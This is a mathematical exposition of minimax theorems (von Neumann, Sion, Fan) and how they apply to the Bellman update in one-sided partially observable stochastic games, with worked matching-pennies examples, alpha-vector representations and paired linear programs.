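For any number $c$, either player 2 has a mixture that holds player 1 to $c$ or less, or player 1 has a mixture that guarantees at least $c$. The proof represents each of player 2's mixtures by a point whose coordinates are player 1's expected payoffs, one for each row. These points form a convex set $P$, because averaging two mixtures averages their payoffs. Let $N$ be the set of points whose coordinates are all at most $c$. If $P$ and $N$ share a point, a mixture that produces that point holds player 1 to $c$ or less, whichever row player 1 picks.

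If $P$ and $N$ have no point in common, a flat surface separates them. This means that there are weights $x_i$, not all zero, and a number $d$ such that

$$\sum_i x_i z_i\le d\ \text{ for every } z \text{ in } N,\qquad \sum_i x_i z_i\ge d\ \text{ for every } z \text{ in } P.$$

No weight can be negative, because points in $N$ can have coordinates as low as we like, and lowering a coordinate with a negative weight would eventually push the sum above $d$. So we can rescale the weights to add up to 1 and treat them as probabilities. The point $(c,\dots,c)$ is in $N$ and its weighted sum is $c$, so $d\ge c$. Player 1 therefore gets at least $c$ against every mixture of player 2 by playing each row $i$ with probability $x_i$.

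Suppose that max-min were smaller than min-max, and choose $c$ strictly between them. Player 2 cannot hold player 1 to $c$, because $c$ is below the min-max value. Player 1 can then guarantee $c$, which is impossible because $c$ is above the max-min value. Max-min is never above min-max, so the two are equal.

In ordinary matching pennies, if player 2 plays heads with probability $q$, player 1 gets $2q-1$ from heads and $1-2q$ from tails. The set $P$ is the line segment from $(1,-1)$ to $(-1,1)$. When $c=-0.2$, $P$ and $N$ don't meet, because the coordinates of every point in $P$ add up to 0 and so can't both be $-0.2$ or less. A line that gives the two coordinates equal weight separates $P$ from $N$, and these weights are player 1's optimal strategy of playing heads half the time. When $c=0$, the two sets touch at $(0,0)$, which corresponds to player 2's optimal choice of $q=1/2$.

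Linear programming offers another proof. The website Theorem of the Day illustrates it with a game between Alice and Bob whose payoffs depend on a red price and a blue price. With prices of 3 and 1, Alice's payoffs are 4 and −6 in the first row and −2 and 4 in the second. Adding 8 to every payoff makes them all positive without affecting anyone's best strategy. Bob then looks for probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$ that make $v$ as small as possible, where

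$$12q_1+2q_2\le v,\qquad 6q_1+12q_2\le v.$$

Dividing by $v$ and writing $x_i=q_i/v$ turns this into a standard linear program. Since $x_1+x_2=1/v$, Bob should maximise $x_1+x_2$ subject to $12x_1+2x_2\le1$ and $6x_1+12x_2\le1$. By the same steps, Alice should minimise $y_1+y_2$ subject to $12y_1+6y_2\ge1$ and $2y_1+12y_2\ge1$. Alice's program is the dual of Bob's, so by a standard theorem the two have the same optimum. This optimum is $4/33$, so the adjusted game has value $33/4$, and subtracting 8 gives the original game's value, $1/4$. Alice should play the first row with probability 3/8, and Bob the first column with probability 5/8.

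### The easier conditions

To apply the convex-concave version to the stage game, let $V$ be any convex, continuous function of the belief, and let $\Pi_1$ and $\Pi_2$ be the players' sets of stage strategies. The payoff $u(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ is still the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next belief.

A stage strategy in $\Pi_1$ is a list of probabilities, one for each of player 1's actions. Any weighted average of two such lists is another such list, so $\Pi_1$ is convex. It is also compact, because every entry lies between 0 and 1, with 0 and 1 allowed. A stage strategy in $\Pi_2$ is a list of probabilities over player 2's actions for every state. We can average two of these state by state, and the same reasoning shows that $\Pi_2$ is convex and compact.

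The payoff is linear in $\pi_1$ because player 1's probabilities cancelled out of the belief formula in the previous section. The probability of each subgame factors as

$$\Pr[a_1,o]=\pi_1(a_1)\,\Pr[o\mid b,a_1,\pi_2],$$

and nothing else in the subsequent part of the payoff depends on $\pi_1$. The immediate part is also an average over player 1's actions. For a fixed $\pi_2$, each action $a_1$ therefore has a definite payoff $u(a_1,\pi_2)$, and $u(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ is the average of these payoffs weighted by $\pi_1$.

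### Convexity in player 2's strategy

The immediate reward is linear in $\pi_2$, so only the value of the next belief could fail to be convex in $\pi_2$. The convexity of $V$ does not guarantee that this value is convex in $\pi_2$, because the next belief is a ratio with player 2's probabilities in both the numerator and the denominator.

The left-or-right example shows the problem. Player 2 goes left with probability $x$ in A and $y$ in B, so after seeing left, player 1 assigns probability $p=x/(x+y)$ to A. Let $V=|2p-1|$ and fix $y=0.2$.

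| $x$ | Probability of left | $V$ after left | Probability times $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.667 | 0.4 |

The middle row's $x$ is the average of the other two, so a convex function could be at most 0.333 there. $V$ after left is 0.5, so it is not convex in $x$. The product in the last column is consistent with convexity, because its middle entry equals the average of the other two. The stage payoff contains only this product.

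The product is convex in general because the probability cancels the denominator of Bayes' rule, as it did in the linear program for the stage value. A convex continuous function is the supremum of the linear functions that lie on or below it, so we can write

$$V(b')=\sup_{\alpha\in\Gamma}\sum_{s'}\alpha(s')\,b'(s')$$

for some set $\Gamma$ of alpha-vectors. A supremum is the smallest number that none of the values exceeds. It is needed in place of a maximum when $V$ becomes infinitely steep at the edge of the belief space. With two states, for example, $V=-\sqrt p$ is convex, but no straight line that stays on or below it touches it at $p=0$.

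Now substitute the formula for the next belief, $\tau$:

$$\Pr[o\mid b,a_1,\pi_2]\;V(\tau)=\Pr[o\mid b,a_1,\pi_2]\;\sup_{\alpha\in\Gamma}\sum_{s'}\alpha(s')\,\frac{\sum_{s,a_2}b(s)\,\pi_2(a_2\mid s)\,T(o,s'\mid s,a_1,a_2)}{\Pr[o\mid b,a_1,\pi_2]}.$$

The denominator is the same for every $\alpha$ and every $s'$. It is also positive, so we can take it outside the supremum, where it cancels with the factor in front:

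$$\Pr[o\mid b,a_1,\pi_2]\;V(\tau)=\sup_{\alpha\in\Gamma}\;\sum_{s,a_2}\pi_2(a_2\mid s)\Big[b(s)\sum_{s'}\alpha(s')\,T(o,s'\mid s,a_1,a_2)\Big].$$

For each fixed $\alpha$, the terms in brackets don't depend on $\pi_2$. The sum weights player 2's probabilities by these constants, so it is linear in $\pi_2$. A supremum of linear functions is convex. At the average of two stage strategies, each linear function takes the average of its values at the two strategies, and neither value exceeds the supremum at that strategy. The supremum at the average is therefore at most the average of the two suprema.

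The full payoff $u$ is the immediate reward plus the sum of these terms, each multiplied by $\gamma\,\pi_1(a_1)$, which is never negative. Both the multiplication and the addition preserve convexity, so $u$ is convex in $\pi_2$.

To interpret this property in terms of information, suppose player 2 tosses a fair coin before the stage to choose between two stage strategies. If player 1 sees the coin after choosing $\pi_1$, player 1's expected payoff is the average of the payoffs against the two strategies. If player 1 never sees it, player 2 is in effect using the average of the two strategies. Convexity means that player 1 does no better without seeing the coin than after seeing it.

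The last condition is that the payoff is continuous. The belief $\tau$ can jump where the probability of an observation reaches zero. In the left-or-right example, player 1's belief after seeing left could be anything when $x$ and $y$ are both tiny. The payoff is still continuous there because $V$ is bounded, so the belief's contribution shrinks to zero along with the observation's probability. Everywhere else, the payoff is continuous because $V$ is.

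Since all the conditions hold, the max-min and min-max values of $u$ are equal when player 1 chooses from $\Pi_1$ and player 2 from $\Pi_2$, and their common value is $(HV)(b)$. Both players have optimal stage strategies, and when both use them, neither can gain in the stage game by switching alone.

The proof for matrices also works here with one change. Each stage strategy of player 2 gives a point whose coordinates are the payoffs $u(a_1,\pi_2)$, one for each of player 1's actions. These points may not form a convex set, because the payoffs are no longer linear in $\pi_2$. We therefore add every point that is at least as high in every coordinate as one of the original points. The enlarged set is convex, because averaging two stage strategies gives payoffs no higher than the average of their payoffs. Each added point is no better for player 2 than some original point, so the rest of the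 proof is unchanged.

### What happens if V is not convex

The following example shows that the two values can differ when $V$ is not convex. The players play one round of matching pennies from a state that both know. Player 1 plays heads with probability $x$ and player 2 with probability $q$, so the expected reward is $(2x-1)(2q-1)$. The next state records player 2's action, and player 1 observes nothing. Player 1's next belief is therefore that player 2 played heads with probability $q$, whatever player 1 did. The stage payoff is

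$$u=(2x-1)(2q-1)+\gamma V(q).$$

Suppose that $\gamma V(q)=1-|2q-1|$, which rises from 0 at $q=0$ to 1 at $q=1/2$ and falls back to 0 at $q=1$. With $s=2x-1$ and $t=2q-1$, which both range from −1 to 1, the payoff is $st+1-|t|$.

If player 1 commits first, player 2 chooses $t$ knowing $s$. Moving $t$ away from 0, in the direction opposite to $s$, lowers both $st$ and $1-|t|$, so player 2 chooses $t=1$ or $t=-1$. Player 1 then gets $-|s|$. Player 1 does best by choosing $s=0$, so the max-min value is 0.

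If player 2 commits first, player 1 replies with $s=1$ when $t$ is positive and $s=-1$ when it is negative. Either way $st=|t|$, so the payoff is $|t|+1-|t|=1$. This holds for every $q$, so the min-max value is 1.

Turning the tent upside down gives the convex function $\gamma V(q)=|2q-1|$, and the payoff becomes $st+|t|$. If player 1 commits first, the payoff cannot be negative, because $st$ is never less than $-|t|$. Player 2 can make it 0 by choosing $t=0$, so the max-min value is 0. If player 2 commits first, player 1's best reply gives $2|t|$, so player 2 again chooses $t=0$ and the min-max value is also 0.

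| $\gamma V(q)$ | Convex? | Max-min | Min-max |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1-\lvert 2q-1\rvert$ | No | 0 | 1 |
| $\lvert 2q-1\rvert$ | Yes | 0 | 0 |

With the tent, being unpredictable protects player 2 in the current round but gives player 1 a more valuable belief. If player 1 has committed to playing heads half the time, player 2 no longer needs this protection and can play heads, which makes both parts of the payoff 0. If player 2 has to commit first, lowering one part of the payoff raises the other by the same amount.

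The proof fails here because player 2's points no longer form a convex set. Each point's first coordinate is the payoff when player 1 plays heads, and its second is the payoff when player 1 plays tails. As $q$ falls from 1 to 0, the point moves from $(1,-1)$ up to $(1,1)$ and then across to $(-1,1)$. Player 2 would like to reach $(0,0)$, halfway between the two ends, but averaging $q=1$ and $q=0$ gives $q=1/2$, which leads to $(1,1)$. Min-max is larger than max-min because no choice of $q$ reaches $(0,0)$.

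A tent like this can never be the exact value function of a one-sided POSG, because it would make player 1 better off being unsure of the state than knowing it. Player 2 sees the state, so the payoff that a player 1 strategy guarantees at $q=1/2$ is the average of the payoffs it guarantees in the two states. A strategy that guarantees 1 at $q=1/2$ must therefore guarantee at least 1 in one of the states, but the tent is 0 in both. Exact value functions are always convex, and so are the estimates that value iteration produces from a convex starting point, as a later section proves.

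### Approximate value functions

Algorithms for larger games often approximate $V$, and the approximation can fail to be convex even when $V$ itself is convex. The max-min and min-max forms of the update may then give different values. If they do, an algorithm that switches between them no longer applies a single well-defined operator.

A small error in $V$ can cause only a small gap between max-min and min-max. Suppose $V$ is within $\epsilon$ of some convex continuous function $W$ at every belief. Replacing $W$ with $V$ changes the stage payoff by at most $\gamma\epsilon$, whatever the players do, so max-min and min-max each change by at most $\gamma\epsilon$. They are equal for $W$, so for $V$ they differ by at most $2\gamma\epsilon$. The tent reaches this bound. It stays within 1/2 of the constant function with $\gamma W=1/2$, so the bound is 1, which is also the actual gap. Lowering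 the peak of the tent from 1 to 0.1 shrinks the gap to 0.1.

Max-min and min-max can be equal even when $V$ is not convex. If the current round of matching pennies had no reward, the payoff would be $1-|2q-1|$. Player 1 could not affect this payoff, and both values would be 0. Convexity guarantees equality for every reward function, so an algorithm with a convex $V$ does not have to check each stage game separately.

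The safest approach is to represent $V$ in a way that keeps it convex. A maximum of alpha-vectors is always convex, but an upper bound made by joining neighbouring known points with straight lines may not be. Suppose that there are two states, and that the value is known to be at most 2 when either state is certain and at most 5 at a belief of 0.5. Joining these points produces another tent, which is not convex. The exact value function is convex, so its value at 0.5 cannot exceed the average of its values at the two ends, which is at most 2. Taking the lower convex hull, which is the highest convex function that does not exceed any of the known bounds, therefore replaces the 5 with a 2 and makes the bound both convex and more accurate.

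### Games with infinitely many states

The argument so far assumes finitely many states, but positions and speeds vary continuously. Yan, Santos and colleagues (2023), in *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms*, extend it to games with continuous states. In one of their examples, player 1 is a vehicle approaching a crossing and player 2 is a pedestrian. The vehicle relies on a neural network that classifies the pedestrian as unlikely, likely or very likely to cross, and does not observe the pedestrian's exact position. The pedestrian sees the full state, which makes this a worst-case analysis for the vehicle.

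Player 1 still has finitely many actions and observations, so one stage leads to finitely many subgames. A belief now spreads probability over a continuous range of states, and an alpha-vector becomes a function $\alpha(s)$ on that range. Its value at a belief is an integral instead of a sum. Yan and colleagues assume that each state and pair of actions can lead to only finitely many next states, so the sum over $s'$ stays finite. In the notation used here, the probability of an observation times the value of the next belief is

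$$\sup_{\alpha\in\Gamma}\int b(s)\sum_{a_2}\pi_2(a_2\mid s)\sum_{s'}T(o,s'\mid s,a_1,a_2)\,\alpha(s')\,ds.$$

The denominator of Bayes' rule cancels, as in the finite case. For each $\alpha$, the integral is linear in $\pi_2$, so the supremum over $\alpha$ is convex in $\pi_2$. Yan and colleagues define their Bellman operator as a max-min for any function $V$, but they prove that it equals the min-max only when $V$ is a supremum of linear functions. The tent shows why they need this restriction.

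Compactness is harder to establish than in the finite case. Player 2's stage strategy specifies a distribution over actions for each of infinitely many states, and a closed and bounded set in infinitely many dimensions need not be compact. Whether $\Pi_2$ is compact depends on how we define closeness between strategies, and the payoff has to be continuous under the same definition. Yan and colleagues call the compactness of the strategy sets straightforward but do not prove it.

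The equality of the two values does not depend on this step. The separation proof needs only finitely many actions for player 1 and payoffs that are convex in $\pi_2$, and both conditions still hold. Without compactness, player 2 might be able to get arbitrarily close to the best payoff without reaching it, so an infimum replaces the minimum. Sion's theorem, the subject of the next section, likewise requires only one of the two strategy sets to be compact.

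A computer can still solve these stage games exactly under further assumptions. Yan and colleagues consider models whose states divide into finitely many regions, with the same rewards and transition probabilities throughout each region. If $V$ is a maximum of finitely many functions that are constant on such regions, the stage game is again a linear program, and the updated function has the same form. But the number of functions grows exponentially with the number of updates, so they use this exact method mainly as the basis for a faster approximate one.

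Equality in every stage game does not by itself show that the whole game has a value. Some zero-sum games with hidden information and uncountably many states have no value. Yan and colleagues therefore restrict their results to games whose overall max-min and min-max values are already known to be equal.

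## What does Sion's theorem add?

Von Neumann's theorem shows that the stage game with payoff $u$ has a value, but the later stages are still valued in $u$ as if player 1 will know player 2's stage strategy $\pi_2$. When $V$ is a supremum over a set $\Gamma$ of alpha-vectors, this means assuming that player 1 learns $\pi_2$ and then picks the best alpha-vector for the next belief.

The assumption is harmless if player 1 can choose an alpha-vector for every action and observation before player 2 chooses $\pi_2$ and still guarantee as much. Proving this requires exchanging another maximum and minimum. Von Neumann's theorem does not apply because player 1 now chooses from $\Gamma$, which may be unbounded, but a theorem that Maurice Sion published in 1958 does.

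### The theorem

Let $X$ and $Y$ be convex sets, at least one of them compact. Player 1 chooses $x$ from $X$ to maximise $f(x,y)$, and player 2 chooses $y$ from $Y$ to minimise it. Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, proved that

$$\sup_{x\in X}\inf_{y\in Y}f(x,y)=\inf_{y\in Y}\sup_{x\in X}f(x,y)$$

under two conditions:

- for each fixed $y$, the payoff is quasi-concave and upper semicontinuous in $x$;
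- for each fixed $x$, the payoff is quasi-convex and lower semicontinuous in $y$.

If $Y$ is the compact set, player 2 has a best choice on both sides of the equation, so minima can replace the infima.

A function is quasi-convex if, for every number $c$, the points where it is at most $c$ form a convex set. It is quasi-concave if, for every $c$, the points where it is at least $c$ form a convex set. Every convex function is quasi-convex, but some quasi-convex functions are not convex, such as $\sqrt{|y|}$, which is concave on each side of zero. A function is lower semicontinuous if, for every $c$, the points where it is at most $c$ form a closed set (one that includes its boundary). Such a function may jump, but it takes the lower value at the jump, whereas an upper semicontinuous function takes the higher value.

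| | Von Neumann, convex-concave version | Sion |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy sets | Both convex and compact | Both convex, at least one compact |
| Payoff in $x$ | Concave | Quasi-concave |
| Payoff in $y$ | Convex | Quasi-convex |
| Continuity | Continuous | Upper semicontinuous in $x$, lower in $y$ |

The sets in Sion's theorem may also have infinitely many dimensions. Semicontinuity is still necessary. Sion gives an example where the payoff lacks the required semicontinuity, and max-min is 0 while min-max is 1.

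Even with the weaker condition on $y$, it is not enough for $V$ to be quasi-convex, because the stage payoff is a sum and the sum of two quasi-convex functions may not be quasi-convex. Take the previous section's stage game, one round of matching pennies followed by $V(q)$, where $q$ is player 2's probability of heads. Let $\gamma V(q)$ equal 1 up to $q=1/2$ and then fall linearly to 0 at $q=1$, so that it never increases and is therefore quasi-convex. With $s=2x-1$ and $t=2q-1$, where $x$ is player 1's probability of heads, the payoff is $st+\gamma V(q)$.

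If player 1 commits first, player 2 does best at one of the two ends, where the payoff is $1-s$ or $s$. Player 1 chooses $s=1/2$, so the max-min value is 1/2. If player 2 commits first, player 1 can raise the payoff to $|t|+\gamma V(q)$, which is never below 1, so the min-max value is 1. At $s=1/2$, the payoff rises from 1/2 to 1 and falls back to 1/2 as $q$ goes from 0 to 1, so it is not quasi-convex. The stage game therefore still needs a convex $V$. Sion's theorem helps by requiring only one of the sets to be compact.

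### Outline of a proof

Sion brought together two earlier lines of work. Hellmuth Kneser, Ky Fan and Claude Berge had proved minimax theorems by separating convex sets, as in the proof for matrices, and Nikaidô had used a fixed-point theorem. Sion's conditions do not guarantee enough convexity for separation or enough continuity for the fixed-point theorem, so Sion instead used a theorem of Knaster, Kuratowski and Mazurkiewicz about sets that cover a simplex. *A Simple Proof of the Sion Minimax Theorem* (Park, 2010) shows that a principle of the same type implies a different fixed-point theorem, from which Sion's result follows.

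The proof outlined here is from Komiya's *Elementary Proof for Sion's Minimax Theorem* (1988) and uses little more than the fact that a line segment is connected. Let $Y$ be the compact set, and let $a$ be any number below the min-max value. The aim is to find a single $x$ that guarantees player 1 more than $a$.

A reply $y$ to $x$ is safe if it keeps player 1's payoff at or below $a$. The safe replies to any $x$ form a closed convex set, because the payoff is lower semicontinuous and quasi-convex in $y$. No $y$ is a safe reply to every $x$, because $a$ is below the min-max value. Since $Y$ is compact, some finite list $x_1,\dots,x_n$ has no safe reply in common.

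Suppose the list has only two members, and move $x$ along the segment from $x_1$ to $x_2$. If every point on the segment had a safe reply, we could reach a contradiction as follows:

1. By quasi-concavity, the payoff at $x$ is at least the smaller of the payoffs at the two ends. A safe reply to $x$ is therefore also a safe reply to $x_1$ or to $x_2$.
2. The safe replies to $x$ form a convex set, which is in one piece. The safe replies to $x_1$ and those to $x_2$ form two closed sets with no point in common. All the safe replies to $x$ must therefore lie in the same one of these sets, so we can label $x$ with "1" or "2".
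3. The label is "1" at $x_1$ and "2" at $x_2$, so it has to change somewhere on the segment.
4. By upper semicontinuity, a safe reply to $x$ is very nearly safe against all points close to $x$, so those points have the same label as $x$. The label can't change anywhere.

Komiya makes "very nearly safe" precise with a second threshold slightly above $a$. Some $x$ on the segment therefore has no safe reply and so guarantees more than $a$.

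For a longer list, we restrict player 2 to the safe replies to $x_n$. The other points in the list have no common safe reply in this smaller set, so by induction some $x'$ has no safe reply in it. Then $x'$ and $x_n$ have no common safe reply, and the argument for two points completes the proof.

In ordinary matching pennies, take $a=-0.1$. The safe replies to heads are the probabilities $q\le0.45$, and the safe replies to tails are $q\ge0.55$. As player 1 lowers the probability of heads from 1, the safe replies shrink to $q\le0.25$ at 0.6 and to $q=0$ alone at 0.55. Below 0.55, no reply is safe until the probability of heads reaches 0.45, where $q=1$ becomes safe. Any probability of heads strictly between 0.45 and 0.55 therefore guarantees player 1 more than −0.1.

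### Choosing the continuation first

To apply the theorem to the stage game, fix player 1's stage strategy $\pi_1$. Let $\bar\alpha$ stand for a complete choice of continuations, one alpha-vector $\alpha_{a_1,o}$ from $\Gamma$ for each action $a_1$ and observation $o$. If the state is $s$ and the players choose $a_1$ and $a_2$, player 1 can expect the later stages to be worth

$$C(s,a_1,a_2)=\sum_{o,s'}\alpha_{a_1,o}(s')\,T(o,s'\mid s,a_1,a_2).$$

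Player 1's expected total when player 2 plays $a_2$ in state $s$ is then

$$Q(s,a_2)=\sum_{a_1}\big[R(s,a_1,a_2)+\gamma\,C(s,a_1,a_2)\big]\,\pi_1(a_1).$$

Averaging over states and over player 2's actions gives

$$g(\bar\alpha,\pi_2)=\sum_s b(s)\sum_{a_2}\pi_2(a_2\mid s)\,Q(s,a_2).$$

The stage payoff $u(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ is the supremum of $g$ over all choices $\bar\alpha$. Each subgame has its own alpha-vector, so player 1 can choose the best one for each subgame separately.

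The function $g$ is linear in $\pi_2$ and in $\bar\alpha$, so it meets all of Sion's conditions on the payoff. Player 2's set $\Pi_2$ is convex and compact. If $\Gamma$ is convex, so is the set of possible choices $\bar\alpha$, and the theorem does not require that set to be compact. This matters for value functions such as $V=-\sqrt p$, the previous section's example of a function that becomes infinitely steep. Its tangent line at $p=0.01$ has the value −0.05 at $p=0$ and −5.05 at $p=1$. The tangent at $p=0.0001$ has the values −0.005 and −50.005. Lines that come closer to the correct value at $p=0$ fall lower at $p=1$, without limit, so any $\Gamma$ that represents this $V$ is unbounded.

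By Sion's theorem,

$$\min_{\pi_2}\sup_{\bar\alpha}g(\bar\alpha,\pi_2)=\sup_{\bar\alpha}\min_{\pi_2}g(\bar\alpha,\pi_2).$$

On the right-hand side, player 2 already knows player 1's stage strategy and continuations. The probabilities that player 2 uses in one state have no effect on $Q$ in any other, so player 2 can minimise state by state. An average of several numbers is never below the smallest of them, so a single action is enough in each state. The result is the value composition of $\pi_1$ and $\bar\alpha$:

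$$\mathrm{valcomp}(\pi_1,\bar\alpha)(s)=\min_{a_2}\,Q(s,a_2).$$

The Bellman update becomes

$$(HV)(b)=\max_{\pi_1}\sup_{\bar\alpha}\sum_s b(s)\,\mathrm{valcomp}(\pi_1,\bar\alpha)(s).$$

A value composition has one number per state, so it is an alpha-vector. If each $\alpha_{a_1,o}$ gives what some strategy guarantees in the later stages, then the value composition gives what player 1 guarantees from each state by playing $\pi_1$ now and following the strategy for $(a_1,o)$ afterwards. This guarantee holds for every $\pi_2$, so player 1 does not need to know $\pi_2$.

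In the left-or-right game, for example, player 1 loses 1 at the first stage if player 2 goes left in A or right in B, and then wins or loses $K$ by guessing the state. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$, $K=0.4$, and player 1 commits to guessing A after left and B after right. In A, going left gives player 1 $-1+0.36=-0.64$ and going right gives $-0.36$, so player 2 goes left. In B, player 2 goes right, which also gives player 1 $-0.64$. The value composition is $-0.64$ in both states, which equals the value of the stage game when player 1 chose the guess after learning $\pi_2$.

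### Why Γ must be convex

In sequential matching pennies, the sup-min and min-sup values differ if $\Gamma$ contains only the alpha-vectors "guess heads" and "guess tails". If player 1 commits to either guess, player 2 picks the other side and player 1 gets −1, so the sup-min value is −1. If player 2 commits first, to heads with probability $q$, player 1 can reply with the better guess, and the min-sup value is 0, as before.

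Adding the average of the two vectors to $\Gamma$ closes the gap. The average corresponds to player 1 guessing heads or tails with equal probability. It is 0 in both states, so committing to it guarantees 0. Adding it does not change $V$, because at any belief its value is at most the larger of the two vectors' values.

*An Elementary Proof of a Minimax Theorem* (Calder, 2025) gives the same example in abstract form. Player 1 chooses $x$ from $\{-1,1\}$, player 2 chooses $y$ from $[-1,1]$, and the payoff is $xy$. The max-min is again −1 and the min-max is again 0. In sequential matching pennies, $x=1$ means guessing heads and $y=2q-1$.

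Adding only the equal average is not always enough. In the version with unequal prizes, player 1 needs unequal weights to guarantee the stage game's value of 1/3.

| Player 1 commits to | Player 2 picks heads | Player 2 picks tails | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess heads | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Guess tails | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Guess heads with probability 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guess heads with probability 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

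The weights that player 1 needs depend on the rewards, so $\Gamma$ should contain every weighted average of its members.

In the left-or-right game, player 1 does not need the averages when $K=0.4$ but does when $K=1$. With $K=1$, committing to guess A after left and B after right gives player 2 a reason to mislead player 1. In state A, going left gives player 1 −0.1 and going right gives −0.9, so player 2 goes right. This commitment guarantees player 1 only −0.9 in each state, and no other pair of definite guesses does better on average. Player 1 can instead follow the signal, guessing A after left and B after right, with probability 7/9. The guess is then worth 5/9 if the signal is truthful and −5/9 if it is misleading, or 0.5 and −0.5 after discounting. Player 1 also loses 1 at the first stage if the signal is truthful, so player 1 gets −0.5 in either state, whatever player 2 does. This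 equals the stage game's value for $K=1$.

### HV does not depend on the choice of Γ

The value composition formula gives the same $HV$ for every convex set $\Gamma$ of alpha-vectors that represents $V$, even though it uses the members of $\Gamma$ and many sets can represent the same $V$. For each such $\Gamma$, the formula equals the max-min value of $u$, and $u$ depends on $\Gamma$ only through the values of $V$ at beliefs.

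Sequential matching pennies gives a simple check. Each alpha-vector is a pair $(h,t)$ of discounted values, $h$ when the coin shows heads and $t$ when it shows tails. One convex set that represents $V$ consists of all weighted averages of $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. Another consists of every linear function that never exceeds $V$, which are the pairs with $h\le1$, $t\le1$ and $h+t\le0$. This larger set is unbounded and contains vectors as poor as $(-100,-100)$. Committing to $(h,t)$ guarantees the smaller of $h$ and $t$, so the best guarantee in both sets is 0, from $(0,0)$.

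A proof can therefore use whichever convex set is most convenient. Discarding a vector that is not the best at any belief does not affect the next update, as long as the algorithm still lets player 1 average the remaining vectors.

### Two linear programs

When finitely many alpha-vectors $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_k$ represent $V$, let $\Gamma$ be the set of all their weighted averages. Player 1 can then find the best value composition with a linear program. It maximises

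$$\sum_s b(s)\,v(s)$$

subject to

$$v(s)\le\sum_{a_1}\Big[R(s,a_1,a_2)\,\pi_1(a_1)+\gamma\sum_{o,i}\lambda_i^{a_1,o}\sum_{s'}\alpha_i(s')\,T(o,s'\mid s,a_1,a_2)\Big]\quad\text{for all }s,a_2,$$

$$\sum_i\lambda_i^{a_1,o}=\pi_1(a_1)\ \text{ for all }a_1,o,\qquad\sum_{a_1}\pi_1(a_1)=1,$$

with no $\pi_1(a_1)$ or $\lambda_i^{a_1,o}$ negative.

The number $v(s)$ is player 1's guarantee in state $s$. It has one upper limit for each of player 2's actions, so the largest $v(s)$ that satisfies all of them is the minimum in the value composition. The variable $\lambda_i^{a_1,o}$ is the probability that player 1 plays $a_1$ and would continue with $\alpha_i$ after observing $o$. For each observation, these probabilities must add up to $\pi_1(a_1)$, the probability of playing $a_1$. With separate weights for the continuations, the program would have to multiply them by $\pi_1(a_1)$, and a product of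 two variables is not linear.

Player 2's program finds the min-max value of $u$. An earlier section described it in words, with $w(s,a_2)$ as the joint probability that the state is $s$ and player 2 plays $a_2$. It minimises $U$ subject to

$$U\ge\sum_{s,a_2}w(s,a_2)R(s,a_1,a_2)+\gamma\sum_o z(a_1,o)\quad\text{for all }a_1,$$

$$z(a_1,o)\ge\sum_{s'}\alpha_i(s')\sum_{s,a_2}w(s,a_2)\,T(o,s'\mid s,a_1,a_2)\quad\text{for all }a_1,o,i,$$

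$$\sum_{a_2}w(s,a_2)=b(s)\quad\text{for all }s,$$

with no $w(s,a_2)$ negative. In the second constraint, $z(a_1,o)$ is the value of a subgame multiplied by the probability of the observation, and it has to be at least as large as what each alpha-vector would give. The last constraint prevents player 2 from changing how likely the current states are.

Each program is the dual of the other, so every variable in one corresponds to a constraint in the other:

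| Variable | Corresponding constraint in the other player's program |
|---|---|
| Player 1's $\pi_1(a_1)$ | $U$ is at least the payoff of action $a_1$ |
| Player 1's $\lambda_i^{a_1,o}$ | $z(a_1,o)$ is at least what $\alpha_i$ gives |
| Player 1's $v(s)$ | The probabilities for state $s$ add up to $b(s)$ |
| Player 2's $w(s,a_2)$ | $v(s)$ is at most player 1's payoff against $a_2$ |

At the start of sequential matching pennies there is one state, one observation and nothing for player 1 to decide. Player 1's program needs only the probabilities $\lambda_1$ of guessing heads and $\lambda_2$ of guessing tails, which add up to 1. It maximises $v$ subject to

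$$v\le\lambda_1-\lambda_2,\qquad v\le\lambda_2-\lambda_1.$$

The first limit applies if player 2 picks heads and the second if player 2 picks tails. Adding them gives $2v\le0$, so the largest possible $v$ is 0, reached at $\lambda_1=\lambda_2=1/2$. Player 2's program also has value 0, reached by picking heads and tails with equal probability.

With the unequal prizes, player 1's limits become $3\lambda_1-\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_2-\lambda_1$. They are equal at $\lambda_1=1/3$, which gives $v=1/3$. Player 2's program also gives 1/3, the stage value found earlier.

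The optimal values agree in both examples because a linear program and its dual have equal optimal values whenever both have solutions that satisfy their constraints. Any stage strategies and continuations satisfy the constraints here, so the best value composition equals the min-max value of $u$. The max-min value of $u$ is at least the best value composition, because player 1 gains nothing by choosing the continuations earlier, and it is at most the min-max value. All three are therefore equal, and for finitely many alpha-vectors this proof needs neither von Neumann's theorem nor Sion's.

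The same argument extends to an infinite $\Gamma$ when there are finitely many states. At each belief, some alpha-vector comes within $\epsilon$ of $V$, both there and at all nearby beliefs. The set of beliefs is compact, so we can choose finitely many of these vectors such that at every belief at least one comes within $\epsilon$ of $V$. Using only these vectors lowers the stage value by at most $\gamma\epsilon$, and $\epsilon$ can be as small as we like. Sion's theorem conveniently justifies the exchange, but it is stronger than this game requires.

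### Fan's theorem

Fan's 1953 theorem, which extends a result of Kneser's, also covers the exchange of max and min. Sion restates it in two forms, one for when player 1's set is compact and one for when player 2's is. When player 2's set is compact, the payoff must be lower semicontinuous in $y$, but player 1's set can be any set. In place of concavity, Fan requires that for any two choices $x_1$ and $x_2$ and any weights, player 1 has a single choice whose payoff against every $y$ is at least the weighted average of the payoffs from $x_1$ and $x_2$. Player 2 must have the mirror-image property. Sion notes that this condition and quasi-concavity are independent, so neither theorem contains the other.

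For the stage game, Fan's condition is slightly easier to meet than convexity of $\Gamma$. For any weighted average of two vectors in $\Gamma$, the set only has to contain a vector that is at least as large in every state. The vectors that player 1's actual strategies guarantee have this property. If player 1 secretly draws one of two strategies at random, player 2 has to respond without knowing which was drawn, so player 1 guarantees at least the weighted average of the two strategies' vectors.

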